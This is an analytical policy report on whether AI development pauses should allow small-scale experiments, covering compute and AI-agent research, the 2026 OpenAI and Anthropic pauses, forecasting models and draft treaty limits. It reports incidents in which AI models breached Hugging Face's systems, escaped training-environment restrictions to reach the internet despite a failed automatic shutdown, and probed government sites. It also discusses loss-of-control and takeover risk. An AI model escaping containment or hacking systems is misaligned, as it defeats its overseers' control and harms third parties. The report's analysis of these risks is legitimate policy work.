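The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that if the ratio changed much over time, the estimate based on near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong. Scher thinks the public evidence leaves the size of the compute bottleneck an open question.

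Their second version includes a term for how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs, and a pause would make them rely more on extrapolation. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the size of a frontier run, the same compute allows a thousand times as many useful experiments. With a limit of 10^22 FLOP and a planned run of 10^26, they would have to extrapolate 10,000-fold, as OpenAI did to predict GPT-4's loss. Nobody has shown that extrapolating this far works equally well for training stability or for the results of reinforcement learning.

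### Research by AI agents

Research labour is becoming much more plentiful. Developers now use AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to write research code, start experiments and watch for faults. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for each workday of human labour. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

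The company followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main figures. Agents' success rate without human help rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not account for the whole increase.

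Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Monitoring is a routine part of running many small experiments, so agents are already well suited to some of the work that a pause would leave legal.

People still choose the direction of the research. According to OpenAI's September report, high-level planning is a minimal fraction of what agents produce. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that agents are much less reliable on real research than benchmarks suggest. One extrapolation from benchmarks implied that on 1 September the best agents could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. That was 133 times the figure of about twelve minutes he derives from OpenAI's internal data.

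Labour probably limits very small experiments more than compute does, so cheap AI agents could make them more productive. One per cent of a million H100s could complete about 3,500 runs of 10^20 FLOP a day. An ordinary team could not design and analyse that many experiments, but a large group of agents might. Some of their effort would be wasted, since parallel researchers often duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in its model of automated research, where doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

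For larger runs, compute would run out first. OpenAI's September report says that compute may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks diminish. Running agents also takes compute, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this as a possible bottleneck separate from compute for experiments. In October the median OpenAI researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at list prices. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the same amount would rent enough H100s for an experiment of 1 to 2 × 10^21 FLOP. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, because list prices include a margin.

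OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or 40 per cent of its staff. Agents evidently replace some of both, but we can't determine the elasticity from these answers. In the equal-weight example above, the answers are consistent with an elasticity of about 0.5 if agents multiply what each person can do, and about 1.2 if agents add a fixed amount of labour. The question was also hypothetical, since no team has had to make that trade.

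### Progress under a limit of 10^22 FLOP

A pause that forbids training runs above 10^22 FLOP would still allow most of the known ways to find a better pre-training method. Two thirds of the innovations Barnett studied needed less than 10^22 FLOP for all their experiments combined, and the limit would apply to each run separately. Recent work comes closer to the limit. DeepSeek's trillion-token test of its new layer connections took up to 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, so the company might have had to shorten the test or use a smaller model.

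If the next improvements resemble most of those that Gundlach and colleagues tested, each will reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss by less than half, and together they will save less than their separate results suggest. This kind of progress would continue at a modest rate during a pause, and AI agents would probably speed it up.

A rarer discovery, a method whose gain grows with compute, could matter much more. If a method had a gain of only 2 at 10^22 FLOP but the same advantage in its exponent as the Transformer had over the LSTM, its gain at 10^26 FLOP would be about 70. A developer would have a good chance of noticing such a method, because the limit would allow runs 50,000 times larger than those in which Gundlach's team could already see the Transformer's advantage. It would be less likely to notice a method whose advantage appears only above 10^22 FLOP, and it could not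 confirm either kind at full size until the pause ended.

The evidence is weakest for reinforcement learning, which has produced some of the largest recent gains but which Barnett and Gundlach both leave out. Forethought cites signs that it works poorly on small models, which would make small-scale research less useful. But during a pause, a developer can still experiment on its existing frontier models, and many of those experiments could stay below 10^22 FLOP if the limit counts only the compute used for new training.

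None of these studies estimates how fast progress would be under such a limit. They indicate that progress would probably continue, and they suggest that much of the benefit would come after the pause, when a developer first used its findings in a large training run.

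## What the 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic stopped and what continued

OpenAI announced pauses in August and September 2026, and Anthropic announced in November that it had postponed a pre-training run. The companies defined what they stopped by a stage of training or a group of models, not by a FLOP threshold. They described what they had stopped in more detail than what they kept running.

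### OpenAI's pause in August

In July, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have "Critical" hacking abilities under the Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, gives both events and rapid progress in the company's own research as reasons for the pause.

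Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then resumed this work one job at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold without naming a date. On 18 August, many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to a more secure environment, with safety work given priority. The announcement does not list pre-training among the work that stopped. In a newsletter that week, OpenAI wrote that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

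OpenAI said it was still doing smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment before going ahead with the large run. The stated aim was safety, but a small reinforcement learning run that shows whether a model cheats at its tasks also shows how quickly it learns them. OpenAI set no public limit on the size of the smaller runs.

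It also did not say how much capabilities R&D went on alongside them. There was probably a good deal, because Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI set its record for experiments per researcher in mid-August. That figure covers experiments of every kind, so it doesn't show how many involved frontier models, but it makes a general slump in research unlikely.

OpenAI named no outside body that could confirm its two-week pause, and it apparently disclosed the pause after it had ended. It did bring in outside groups to examine the Hugging Face breach (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*), but investigating a breach is different from checking that training has stopped.

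The two weeks gave OpenAI time to strengthen its research environments, have its own testers attack them, and extend its monitoring. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, the company was preparing Astra for release. The model was on the market by 11 September (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*), less than four weeks after the pause was announced.

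### OpenAI's pause in September

On 20 September an internal research model got around the restrictions on its training environment and gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

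OpenAI's incident report links the pause to this escape, but TechSpot reported that the company announced the pause only after disclosing several other incidents on 25 September. The pause covered training, evaluations and any use of tools by its most capable models. It was broader than the August pause, during which smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. There is no public information about small experiments with less capable models, which a pause worded this way would permit.

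The restriction on tools may still have slowed such experiments, because an AI agent without tools cannot run code or start experiments. If the pause included the agents that researchers used every day, the researchers would have had to work with weaker ones until it ended. OpenAI's wording does not make clear whether the pause included those agents.

OpenAI said it would resume training after validating its fixes and completing more adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* includes a company statement that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops. OpenAI itself decided when it had met its conditions. The outside assessors described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* did not arrive until November.

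OpenAI also stopped training the model that had escaped and planned a new run with better alignment. This wastes some of the compute already used, but the new run can use what the company learned from the old one, as it could use the results of an experiment, along with any improvements its researchers have found since.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Small experiments would not need it. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and can halt the model output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. A company that can do this could probably also stop many of its small experiments quickly if a future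 pause required it.

### Anthropic's delayed pre-training run

Anthropic had already paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after two security incidents. No incident prompted the delay it announced on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, stressed that the decision was proactive.

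Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the parameter files that a thief could copy). It also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models) to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS, 2026) adds that the company postponed some product launches.

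EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that Anthropic's delay applies to pre-training, not to all of its R&D. The most direct statement about small experiments comes from a weak source, AiSeek's automated news summary *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026). It cites TechCrunch as reporting that smaller internal R&D will continue.

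A run that starts in January can therefore use six more weeks of ablations and sweeps. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 7 to 13 months, the range that Forethought calculated from past progress, those six weeks are equivalent to 8 to 15 per cent more training compute. Moving the staff probably affects small experiments more than the new start date does, because many of those employees would otherwise have worked on capabilities R&D, though AI agents could do some of that work.

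By then, Anthropic had evaluators embedded in the company who might be able to see whether pre-training has started. A frontier run is much easier to notice than a change in the purpose of small experiments. The delay was still in force in early December, and Anthropic will decide when it ends.

### How the AI Futures Project's model works

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time the delay gains. It uses a computer model that it introduced in December 2025 and has since adapted to compare policies. The original model turns research inputs into dates in six steps:

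1. It combines human programmers and AI agents into a single quantity of coding labour. The better the agents, the more labour there is.
2. It combines that labour with the compute available for experiments, using the same type of formula as Whitfill and Wu. The result measures how much experimental work the company can do.
3. It multiplies this by "research taste", the skill of choosing useful experiments and interpreting them correctly, to get research effort.
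4. Research effort accumulates and raises software efficiency, which measures how much capability a developer gets from each FLOP. Each further improvement takes more effort than the last.
5. It multiplies software efficiency by training compute to get effective compute. If both double, effective compute is four times as large.
6. Effective compute determines how good the AI systems are at coding and at research taste. Those abilities go back into steps 1 and 3, and the calculation moves forward in time.

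The forecast is the date when the systems reach a defined level. One level is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is as good at AI research as the best humans and can automate all of AI R&D. Many of the model's inputs are uncertain, so the group draws them at random from a plausible range and repeats the calculation many times. To evaluate a policy, the group compares the dates with and without it and reports the median difference.

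### Why a delay of six weeks gains only days

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model in which delaying the pre-training run by six weeks while R&D continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this postponement. He estimates that Anthropic's new 14-day waiting period would gain more time if the company kept applying it to every new AI model.

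In terms of the six steps, the delay temporarily limits training compute. The company keeps its researchers, its compute for experiments and all the software efficiency it has built up, but it loses the help the new model would have given to research during those six weeks.

A simple calculation, separate from the group's model, shows how small that help would have to be. Suppose the new model would make research faster by a fraction s. After a delay of 42 days, research is behind by 42 × s days of work at the old speed. The company then catches up at the new, faster speed, so the final postponement is 42 × s / (1 + s) days:

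| Speed-up from the new model | Postponement |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 2 days |
| 8 per cent | 3 days |
| 25 per cent | 8 days |
| 50 per cent | 14 days |
| 100 per cent | 21 days |

Lifland's estimate therefore implies that a new model would speed up research by only 5 to 8 per cent. That figure is plausible if the company can keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning in the meantime. It would be too low if the next model were a large step forward.

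In the original AI Futures model, capability rises smoothly as effective compute grows, which makes it hard to represent the jumps in capability between generations of real AI systems. If the delayed run produced the first system that could automate most research, or the first with some dangerous ability, the delay could postpone that capability by close to the full six weeks.

The calculation above assumes that only one model is late. A company that trains its models one after another, with the same people and chips, might also start every later run six weeks late. But new chips would keep arriving during the delay, so the later runs could be larger.

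Some of Anthropic's other choices could raise or lower the figure. Moving more than 100 people to safety work slows capabilities R&D, and the scenario in which the run is delayed but research continues doesn't account for that slowdown. But if the company used the chips reserved for pre-training for capabilities experiments, research would speed up and the delay might gain almost nothing.

The result also depends on how well AI labour can replace compute, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle. If experiments are the bottleneck, a better model adds little to research, so going without one matters less than it would if labour were a good substitute for compute.

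A delay at Anthropic postpones dangerous capabilities worldwide only if no other developer would reach them first. If a rival kept to its own schedule, the world might not gain even the two or three days.

There is therefore little reason to trust the exact number. The broader conclusion, that the gain is much shorter than the delay, is more reliable, unless the delayed run is the decisive one or holds up all later runs. If Anthropic had also stopped its R&D, it would have lost roughly the full six weeks.

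### What the companies gave up

The companies did face some setbacks. OpenAI wrote in August that its security work had caused great cost and delay to frontier research, and that the new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much compute as the model activity it covered. Anthropic postponed its next model and some products less than two weeks after its stock market debut raised $81 billion. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the debut as the largest on record.

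Both companies also have reasons for not stopping altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely if they slow down at the most dangerous stage. Pachocki, quoted in Willison (2026), says the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI, but that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

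Critics think the companies have given up too little. Lifland wants AI R&D itself to pause as soon as possible, which would include the experiments Anthropic is continuing. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects to Anthropic's wider strategy of leading the industry by example, arguing that a company that stays in front also draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence. After the summer pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that they were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

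The critics are right that these pauses did little to limit preparation for the next large run. But OpenAI's pause was meant to contain models that could break into other people's computers, and an ablation on a billion-parameter model poses no such danger. A pause meant to contain a model can reasonably allow small experiments, but allowing them is much harder to justify when the goal is to postpone more capable models.

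Anthropic's delay is a mix of both kinds. Amodei presents it as a step towards slowing the frontier, but two or three days is very little by that standard. The delay also gives more than 100 people at least six weeks to work on security and alignment before the next model exists, and what they fix in that time may matter more than when the run begins.

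## Arguments for permitting and for forbidding small-scale research

People who argue about small experiments often want different things from a pause. Some want a halt, in which frontier models stop improving until a condition is met. Others want research and progress to continue more slowly, which they call pacing. An argument can be strong against one of these goals and weak against the other.

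### Improvements that build up during a pause

According to the accumulation argument, a pause that permits preparatory research delays progress only briefly and then releases it in a jump. Developers keep the better training methods they find during the pause and can apply them all at once when it ends. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this unused progress a "software overhang" and gives it as one of his main reasons for wanting to slow research as well as training runs.

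The size of the jump follows from a short formula. Suppose research normally multiplies training efficiency by g each year, so that reaching a given capability takes 1/g as much compute as it did a year earlier. If research continues at a fraction r of its normal rate during a pause of t years, the first run afterwards gains a factor of

g^(rt)

This is a compute-equivalent gain over the methods known when the pause began.

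Estimates of g vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2 and 50. This estimate includes gains from better data and post-training as well as better algorithms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has used 3.

| Length of pause and rate of research | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
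| Six months at the full rate | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| One year at the full rate | 2 | 3 | 10 | 50 |
| Two years at the full rate | 4 | 9 | 100 | 2,500 |
| Two years at half the rate | 2 | 3 | 10 | 50 |
| Two years at a tenth of the rate | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

If research makes training compute ten times more effective each year (g = 10), continuing it at the full rate during even Anthropic's six-week delay would be equivalent to adding 30 per cent more training compute. At Forethought's slower rates of progress, the gain would be 8 to 15 per cent.

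Nobody has measured r. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who writes on this subject in his own name, expects research to slow if a pause reduces capabilities work and the compute for experiments. A pause on only final training runs might reduce neither, and r could exceed 1 if the idle chips were used for experiments.

The estimate of g may also be out of date. According to *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's overall capabilities progress doubled in speed between October 2025 and October 2026. If better research explained all of that, a g of 10 would have become 100, because two years of progress would now fit into one. But capabilities also rise with compute, and METR's public report omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For long pauses, though, the formula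 overestimates the gains from research, because it assumes that improvements never get harder to find.

Without a pause, the developer would have found the same methods and used them sooner, so the jump doesn't make it stronger than it would otherwise have been. The harm is that the pause gains less time than it appears to. The lasting delay to research is only (1 − r)t years, where t is the length of the pause in years and r is the rate of research during it as a fraction of the normal rate. A one-year pause with research at 80 per cent of its normal rate therefore puts the developer about two and a half months behind. Outsiders also get less warning, since the developer may skip intermediate models that they could otherwise have studied.

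*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay that favours limits on research compute over short pauses, makes this second point using the idea of a "critical window", the period just before a dangerous capability appears. Preparation is most useful then because the models closely resemble the ones people are worried about. A six-month pause that ends before the window opens adds no time inside it. If developers are still catching up when they reach the window, they pass through it faster than they would have without the pause.

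Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) share the worry that developers would store up algorithmic improvements during a pause and progress faster afterwards, but they also give the best reply to it. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, they consider Pachocki's suggested limit on how low a model's pre-training loss may go. They would support this limit even though it leaves developers free to improve their algorithms, because stored improvements do net harm only if the later speed-up outweighs the time the limit first gained. Whoever controls the limit could also lift it gradually, so that developers never get to use all their stored improvements at once.

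They add that almost every way of slowing AI lets some capacity for faster progress build up. For example, a company that moves chips from research to serving customers can move them back. Forbidding experiments would therefore shrink the jump when the pause ends but not eliminate it, because developers would also have more and better chips by then.

### Dangerous capability in smaller runs

A second argument for forbidding research applies even if the pause never ends. Better methods reduce the compute needed for any given capability, so a training run under a fixed compute threshold could eventually produce the kind of model that the pause was supposed to prevent. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues therefore combine a limit of 10^24 FLOP with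 restrictions on research. They concede that prohibiting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea" (quoted by Forethought) but consider it necessary here.

The largest run known to Epoch AI used about 500 times as much compute as the draft would allow. If research continued at the full rate, better methods would make up that factor, and the threshold would fail, in nine years with a g of 2, in under six with a g of 3 and in under three with a g of 10. Carlsmith makes a similar calculation for a rogue developer that keeps working while the leader is paused. He assumes the compute needed halves every eight months, so a rogue with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

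PauseAI expects that people will one day be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. It would therefore consider limits on hardware improvements and on publishing efficient methods.

Forethought argues that much of the measured progress came from methods that help most in very large runs. If so, the institute's estimate of a threefold annual fall is too high for runs held at 10^24 FLOP. This is a good reply as far as algorithms are concerned.

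The argument is less convincing for data, which Epoch AI thinks accounts for most of the gains. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute used to train that model. Today's frontier models would remain available as teachers during a pause, so small runs might approach today's frontier fairly quickly. But there is no teacher for capabilities that no model has yet, which are the ones a pause is mainly supposed to prevent.

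Carlsmith would tighten the compute limits as methods improve. He thinks a large coalition of countries could hold off the most dangerous systems this way for at least a few years, though probably not for decades. The tighter limits would also restrict ordinary developers. With research at the full rate and a g of 10 (a tenfold efficiency gain each year), a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 within two years, which would make Hugging Face's phone model illegal.

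### The temptation to resume early

A developer that keeps preparing also has more to gain from breaking the pause. In the table above, with a g of 10, resuming brings a tenfold gain after one year and a hundredfold gain after two. The longer a pause lasts, the harder it is to keep. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* makes this argument and adds that more actors can reach the forbidden level as doing so gets cheaper.

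Theft makes the problem worse, because a company can keep its promise and still have its improvements stolen by someone who made no such promise. Lifland worries that China could steal them. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the American lead means much while foreign states can copy algorithmic secrets or steal model weights.

Carlsmith's analysis of the incentives provides a reply, although he was not writing about small experiments. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country rushes to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and gets there first, 60 per cent if a rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have reason to rush too. If the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning is probably not worth that. A larger stored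 gain therefore mainly tempts people who doubt the danger and people who expect others to break the pause first, and both groups exist.

A ban on research creates an incentive to cheat, because a secret programme gains a lead that it would not have if everyone else had kept experimenting. Permitting research keeps rivals who follow the rules closer to level with any that cheat.

### Direct danger and safety research

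The first argument for permitting small experiments is that the models they produce are too weak to do much harm, so a pause meant to contain dangerous models need not cover them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes a similar point about the frontier models of 2023, writing that they could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks.

The small size of a training run gets less reassuring as methods improve. If training efficiency triples every year, then after three years a run of 10^24 FLOP is equivalent to one of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP with the original methods, which is above PauseAI's limit for models of GPT-4's level. Someone who wants to postpone frontier models can also answer that what matters is the results of an ablation, not the small model it produces.

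The AI agents that run the experiments may be more dangerous than the models they train. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for Progress, lists loss of control among the main risks of automating this research. It raises the possibility that a model with harmful tendencies could be in full charge of developing its successors.

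The safety-research argument is stronger. The point of a pause is to gain time to make AI safe, and much of that work involves training models. For example, to find out whether a test can detect a deceptive model, researchers may train a model to deceive and then apply the test. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, sometimes train extra models for comparison. A rule that forbade all of these runs would defeat much of the purpose of the pause. Carlsmith thinks the key goal of slowing down is alignment research on actual AI systems, including research done by AI itself.

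Amodei agrees about the purpose but doubts that small models serve it well. Studying the alignment of early models, he writes, was like trying to learn human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria", while current models are an almost endless source of insight. If he is right, the most valuable safety research uses existing frontier models. A rule that permits new models of 10^21 FLOP but forbids further training of existing frontier models would then protect the less useful kind of safety research.

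Carlsmith reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think people are not currently intelligent enough to solve alignment and should use a pause to enhance human intelligence first. On that view, safety research gives little reason to permit training, although Yudkowsky has supported some interpretability work. Carlsmith objects that biological enhancement would probably take more than a decade, which is longer than he expects a halt to last.

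A more practical objection is that safety research can also improve capabilities. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In a case where full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving some of the customers' compute to safety research early on lowers that chance to 51 per cent. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, including a fixed limit on how much service customers may lose, but they suggest that protecting safety research could matter more than stopping other experiments. Gan also finds that a developer loses little by committing to a division of compute in advance, unless safety work also advances capability.

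One compromise is to restrict capabilities R&D and exempt safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be simpler and harder to evade. They still prefer an exemption, because it lets companies use the rest of their compute to improve safety. The exemption's value depends on whether auditors can tell safety research from capabilities work.

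### Universities, honest developers and idle staff

A ban based on size would also apply to universities and small companies, most of which are not preparing a frontier run. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that restricting research by companies, startups and academics would be politically damaging. The US Constitution also limits such restrictions. Fist and colleagues want any policy to affect only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.

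A regulator could avoid most of this harm by restricting only developers with a lot of compute. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little compute as negligible for their purposes. But exempt research could still help frontier developers, since many of the innovations that Barnett studied took little compute and frontier developers can read what universities publish.

Another argument for permitting research is that a ban would be hard to enforce. An algorithmic project needs far less conspicuous equipment than a frontier run. If inspectors cannot find such projects, only honest developers will stop, so the ban will help the least trustworthy. Carlsmith thinks this is one of the hardest problems for an international agreement. He compares it to the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated for years by running a huge secret programme. He thinks surveillance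 thorough enough to rule out secret AI research would be much scarier than monitoring chips. Fist and colleagues likewise want to avoid rules that systematically put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about rules within one country. Governments already forbid some kinds of research on pathogens and chemical weapons, and seriously enforcing such a law usually deters most people, even if a few evade it. AI research also depends on compute for experiments, which gives inspectors something to look for.

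Parrack's figures suggest that an honest country could tolerate some cheating if it had enough chips. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American lab does research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one of equal capability. The United States could therefore give up some of that speed for safety without falling behind. This advantage would allow it to slow its research but not to halt it completely, since a country that does no research falls behind one that does a little.

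Permitting small-scale research may also help a developer keep its researchers. If a pause leaves them with no experiments to run, they may move to rivals, and the developer would lose skills it later needs, perhaps including the skills to make its models safe. None of the proposals considered here relies on this argument. It is stronger when only one company pauses, because researchers would have few places to continue their work under a pause that covered every major developer.

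Fist and colleagues propose moving talent and compute to safety research, defences against AI misuse and new applications, and Anthropic has already done something similar with more than 100 people. Some researchers might not want the new work. Keeping them on their old experiments would solve that problem, but it would also keep their company fully prepared for its next large training run.

### Who wants a halt and who wants slower progress

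The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI both want a halt, but they treat research differently. The institute's proposed agreement would stop dangerous advances in capabilities, including those from research, but let people keep using current, safe applications. PauseAI concentrates on training runs. It exempts narrow systems, such as those that diagnose cancer from images, and would ban more powerful general models, permanently if necessary, unless someone could guarantee their safety.

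The AI Futures Project wants slower progress now and a stricter regime later. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capabilities R&D to 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up a lasting regime, either the institute's halt or the project's own plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's plan, published in July, would delay superintelligence until 2040.

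| | Aim | Small-scale capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher and colleagues) | International halt | Restrict it, alongside a limit of 10^24 FLOP per run |
| PauseAI | Halt for general models above GPT-4's level | Require approval above a small size; consider limits on publication |
| AI Futures Project (Larsen and Dean) | Slower progress, then a lasting regime | Limit its total compute |
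| Amodei | Slower progress | Let it continue, with outside evaluators inside the companies |
| Carlsmith | The ability to slow or stop when safety requires it | Restrict it at home if necessary; rely mainly on compute limits abroad |
| Leicht | Slower progress | Limit resources first, then how fast capabilities may advance |
| Institute for Progress (Fist and colleagues) | Slower progress only if specified dangers appear | Move resources away from the riskiest automated research |

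In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later from a worse position. He would combine limits on resources, safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and a limit on how much progress they may make at a time. He finds resource limits easy to measure but also fairly easy to game. A limit on progress would count an improvement whether it came from a large training run or a thousand ablations, if someone could measure it.

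Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The Institute for Progress says that paced automated research might still improve AI much faster than today. Neither position gives a reason to ban small experiments as such.

The AI Futures Project's long-term plan is almost the reverse of a training pause. As Forethought describes it, the largest training runs would grow from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035, while algorithmic progress slowed. Forethought doubts that this would work, because larger runs make some improvements obvious. For example, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat the older LSTM at today's scale. If Forethought is right, research restrictions are least effective when runs grow, which is also when they are most needed.

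### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes are about facts. The institute's case for restricting research would be much weaker if g were 2 for developers confined to runs below 10^24 FLOP, and much stronger if it were 10. Lifland's case depends on r, which companies could estimate from their own records during a pause. Carlsmith and the institute disagree partly about whether inspectors could detect forbidden research in another country. Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree about whether people can learn to align powerful models by studying current ones, and research during a pause might provide some evidence.

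Other disputes would remain even if all the facts were known. If safe superintelligence would save lives, some people would die because it was delayed. Carlsmith puts the average risk of death at about 0.75 per cent a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1 per cent a year. He calculates that, even if superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people alive today, generally finds a delay of at most a few years worthwhile. Carlsmith gives great weight to future generations and would accept a longer delay. The choice of whose interests to count also affects whether to permit small experiments, because some accumulated progress from them is acceptable during a short delay but not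 during a long one.

People also differ over which mistake is worse. Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capabilities R&D than let dangerous work through. Fist and colleagues prefer policies that do little harm if the danger turns out to be small. Both admit that the evidence is uncertain, so more of the same evidence might not settle their disagreement. It might not settle disagreements about surveillance either. Two people could agree on how much inspection it would take to enforce a research ban and still disagree about whether a government with such powers was the greater danger.

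## Rules that ban research by its subject

A ban on preparatory research has to define that research clearly enough for researchers to follow and courts to apply. The fullest attempt so far is the draft international agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later. The restrictions would stay in place until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. Article IV limits the size of training runs and Article VIII restricts research by subject, so a lawful experiment would have to satisfy both.

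### Three bands for training runs

Under Article IV, a developer could carry out any training run of up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, it would have to give its training code, data and an estimate of the total FLOP to the Coalition Technical Body, an international agency that the agreement would create. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The agency could ask for copies of the model during training and order a halt if the model showed worrying abilities. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal.

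The agreement sets a lower training limit for models made before it took effect. It treats all further training of these models as post-training, and forbids post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP.

| Compute used in the run | New model | Further training of an older model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Report and approval | Report and approval |
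| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Report and approval | Illegal |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Illegal | Illegal |

The agency could make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

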